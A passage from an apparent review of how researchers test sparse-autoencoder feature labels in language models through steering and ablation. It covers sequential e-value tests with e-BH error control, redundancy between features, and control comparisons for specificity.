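Even without that filter, the selection depended on steering results as well as activations, because the researchers tuned two of its settings to increase the concept ratings of steered texts at layer 32, using seven of their eleven forums. They kept layer 17 and the other four forums out of the tuning, so the result is less likely to be just a product of that tuning. However, they could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with features from LlamaScope, a public set of dictionaries for that model.

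### Why the results differ

| Study | Units | How the researchers chose them | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | neurons | label scores | a swap produced the other prompt's answer |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | mainly dictionary features | at random within layers | a judge matched the label to steered text |
| Arad and colleagues, main test | dictionary features | at random, then by output score | promoted tokens appeared in the text |
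| Jørgensen and Hansen | dictionary features | best matches to topic tags | a judge found the topic in steered text |

Labels can be poor guides to the effects of most features and still work well for a carefully selected few. If only 2% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 had the effects their labels suggest, that would still be more than 2,600 features, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen needed only 50 matches per forum.

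This doesn't explain why choosing by activation would find those features. Their method may tend to select features for broad topics, because a feature has to be active on a large enough share of a post. A feature that stays active throughout posts about China may be better at changing a text's topic than one that is active on a single word. They also tried 20 steering strengths and chose one for each feature. A single strength would be too weak for some features and too strong for others.

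An intervention that fails as steering can still support a label. Feature 9508 at layer 8 of one of Arad and colleagues' models is active on words like "primary" and has a very low output score. When they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over. The repetition made this a failure as steering, but it supports the input label, because the later layers responded as they might if the previous word had been "primary".

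### A sequential test for many features

Testing thousands of features by ablation creates the same risk of chance findings as searching through their activations. To deal with this, Khera tests the hypothesis that the model does not need a given feature for the task, collecting evidence from paired ablations one observation at a time.

The running score described earlier is an e-value, a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* traces the modern framework to work by Vovk and Wang and by Grünwald and colleagues. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains that multiplying independent e-values gives another e-value, so evidence can build up as data arrive.

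A simple version, which isn't Khera's exact test, starts with a score of 1. For each new prompt, the researcher runs the model with and without the feature. The researcher multiplies the score by 1.5 if ablating the feature lowers the probability of the correct answer, and by 0.5 if ablating it raises the probability. For a useless feature, both outcomes are equally likely, so the expected multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1. After ten falls and one rise in probability, the score is 1.5¹⁰ × 0.5, or about 29. The researcher can stop there, because a useless feature has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a score of 20.

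To limit false discoveries across K features, Khera uses a procedure called e-BH. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at least

K / (kα),

where α is the tolerated share of false discoveries. It then keeps the first k features. With 89 features and α = 0.05, a list of one would need an e-value of 1,780, and a list of six would need six values of at least 297.

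The guarantee has a short proof. Every feature in the list of k has an e-value E of at least K/(kα), so 1/k is at most αE/K. Each false discovery adds 1/k to the false share of the list, so that share is at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all the useless features. There are at most K useless features, each with an expected e-value of at most 1, so the expected false share is at most α. The proof doesn't require the features to be independent, which is useful because features in one dictionary often activate together.

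Khera applied the test to GPT-2 Small on a task where the model must work out who receives something, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The procedure kept six of 89 candidate features, and five of the six had published interpretations that fitted the task. This is encouraging, but hard to judge without knowing how many of the other 83 also had fitting interpretations. Knockoffs, the method that Enkhbayar used, kept no features on the same data, but they test for an association, whereas ablation tests for an effect.

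Even a very large e-value would show only that the model needs the feature for this task, which could be true under several different labels. To estimate the size of an effect, a researcher could instead use the method in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026). It gives confidence intervals that remain valid with repeated checking, and it shows how much the answer depends on which interventions the researcher samples.

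### When an edit has no effect

If ablating a feature doesn't change the output, another feature may be producing the same effect. Suppose the output is the larger of two features' activations, and both are 1. Ablating either feature alone leaves the output at 1, but ablating both reduces it to 0. Testing one feature at a time would wrongly suggest that neither affects the output.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied features that respond to a single word and its variants. Ablating these features significantly lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and dictionary. In a check on LlamaScope, ablation lowered the word's score for 88% of 2,872 features. But the word stayed within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time, so a word ranked fifth would usually stay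 in the top ten.

Cho and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, though a small drop in the score may also leave the rank almost unchanged. In either case, a researcher who recorded only ranks could miss an effect on the scores. Effects also varied by type of word. Across six models, ablation changed the score by more than 0.1 for 58% of features for numbers, but only 13% of features for ordinary nouns.

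The steering may also be too weak to reveal a feature's effect. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that, in a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of features at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 did not reach the required response within the tested range of strengths. These features may not have the effect, or they may need stronger steering.

A poor choice of task can also hide an effect, especially if the feature supports an operation rather than a fixed piece of information. Hoang and colleagues studied features that are active when a model copies a word from earlier in the prompt. The copied word differs between prompts, so ablation should lower the score of a different word each time. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a different answer, and ablation lowers only that answer's score, by 2. Averaged over all the prompts, the score of the correct answer falls by 2, but the score of any one of these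 words falls by only 0.002.

Hoang and colleagues ablated the same features in many contexts and compared how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Few features had a consistent effect in a single direction. For copying and rule-following tasks, the effects were mostly scattered. Features linked to facts about cities had more regular effects, though these usually varied along several directions. A label like "copies the word that followed last time" could therefore be correct even if steering with the feature never promotes a recognisable set of words.

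### When an edit has an effect

An ablation's effect is weak evidence for a feature's label if ablating almost any feature would have an effect. *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) reports 392 single-feature ablations in a model that forecasts time series, and every one made the forecasts worse. Those results suggest that the model uses the features, but they can't show that one is correctly labelled "sudden change" and another "seasonal pattern". The ablations would support those labels only if each one worsened forecasts more on the kind of data that the feature's label names than on other data.

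*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures how specific an intervention's effect is by dividing the drop in the targeted output by the average change in all the others. If the ratio is near 1, the effect can't be distinguished from general damage. For example, if ablating a language model's "mathematics" feature lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on maths and 9 points on history, the label would gain little support, despite the large effect on maths.

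Steering can cause general damage by putting the model in a state that ordinary text would never produce. Steering edits lie almost entirely outside the variation that Guo and colleagues observed between similar prompts, and Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage". Ablation sets a feature to zero, a value that sparse features often take, but zero may still be unnatural for a maths feature when the text is about maths. Interchange has an advantage because each copied value came from a real input, although copying only some of the values can still create a mixture that no text would produce.

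Steering may also show only that a feature promotes a word. Feature 8827 at layer 22 promotes "hair". Moderate steering made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess, and strong steering made it repeat "hair". Neither result shows that the feature represents hair as a topic. A better test would be whether the model starts mentioning combs, barbers and shampoo, which are related to hair but not forms of the word.

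Steering may promote a different word from the one in the label. Feature 6820 at layer 18 is active on "contact", but amplifying it made the model repeat "lenses". Someone who saw only the steered text might label the feature "eyewear". They would be able to correct that mistake by reading the texts that activate the feature, and steered text can also help correct a label based only on activations.

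Steered text can also suggest a better label. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified their "equipment" feature, the model answered a question about eco-friendly holidays with advice about shoes. If more prompts gave the same result, it would be worth testing the narrower label "shoes" on new texts. When they amplified the "Spain" feature, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish, and the automatic judge gave the text a concept rating of 0. That rating was arguably wrong, so researchers should read some of the steered texts as well as score them.

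A convincing causal test needs controls. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) first checks that a feature's activations match a concept on new data. It then calls the feature causal for a particular output only if intervening on the feature has a large effect that exceeds the effects of matched control features and is specific to the concept. For a "mathematics" feature in a language model, suitable controls would be features from the same layer that are active about as often and as strongly but have unrelated labels.
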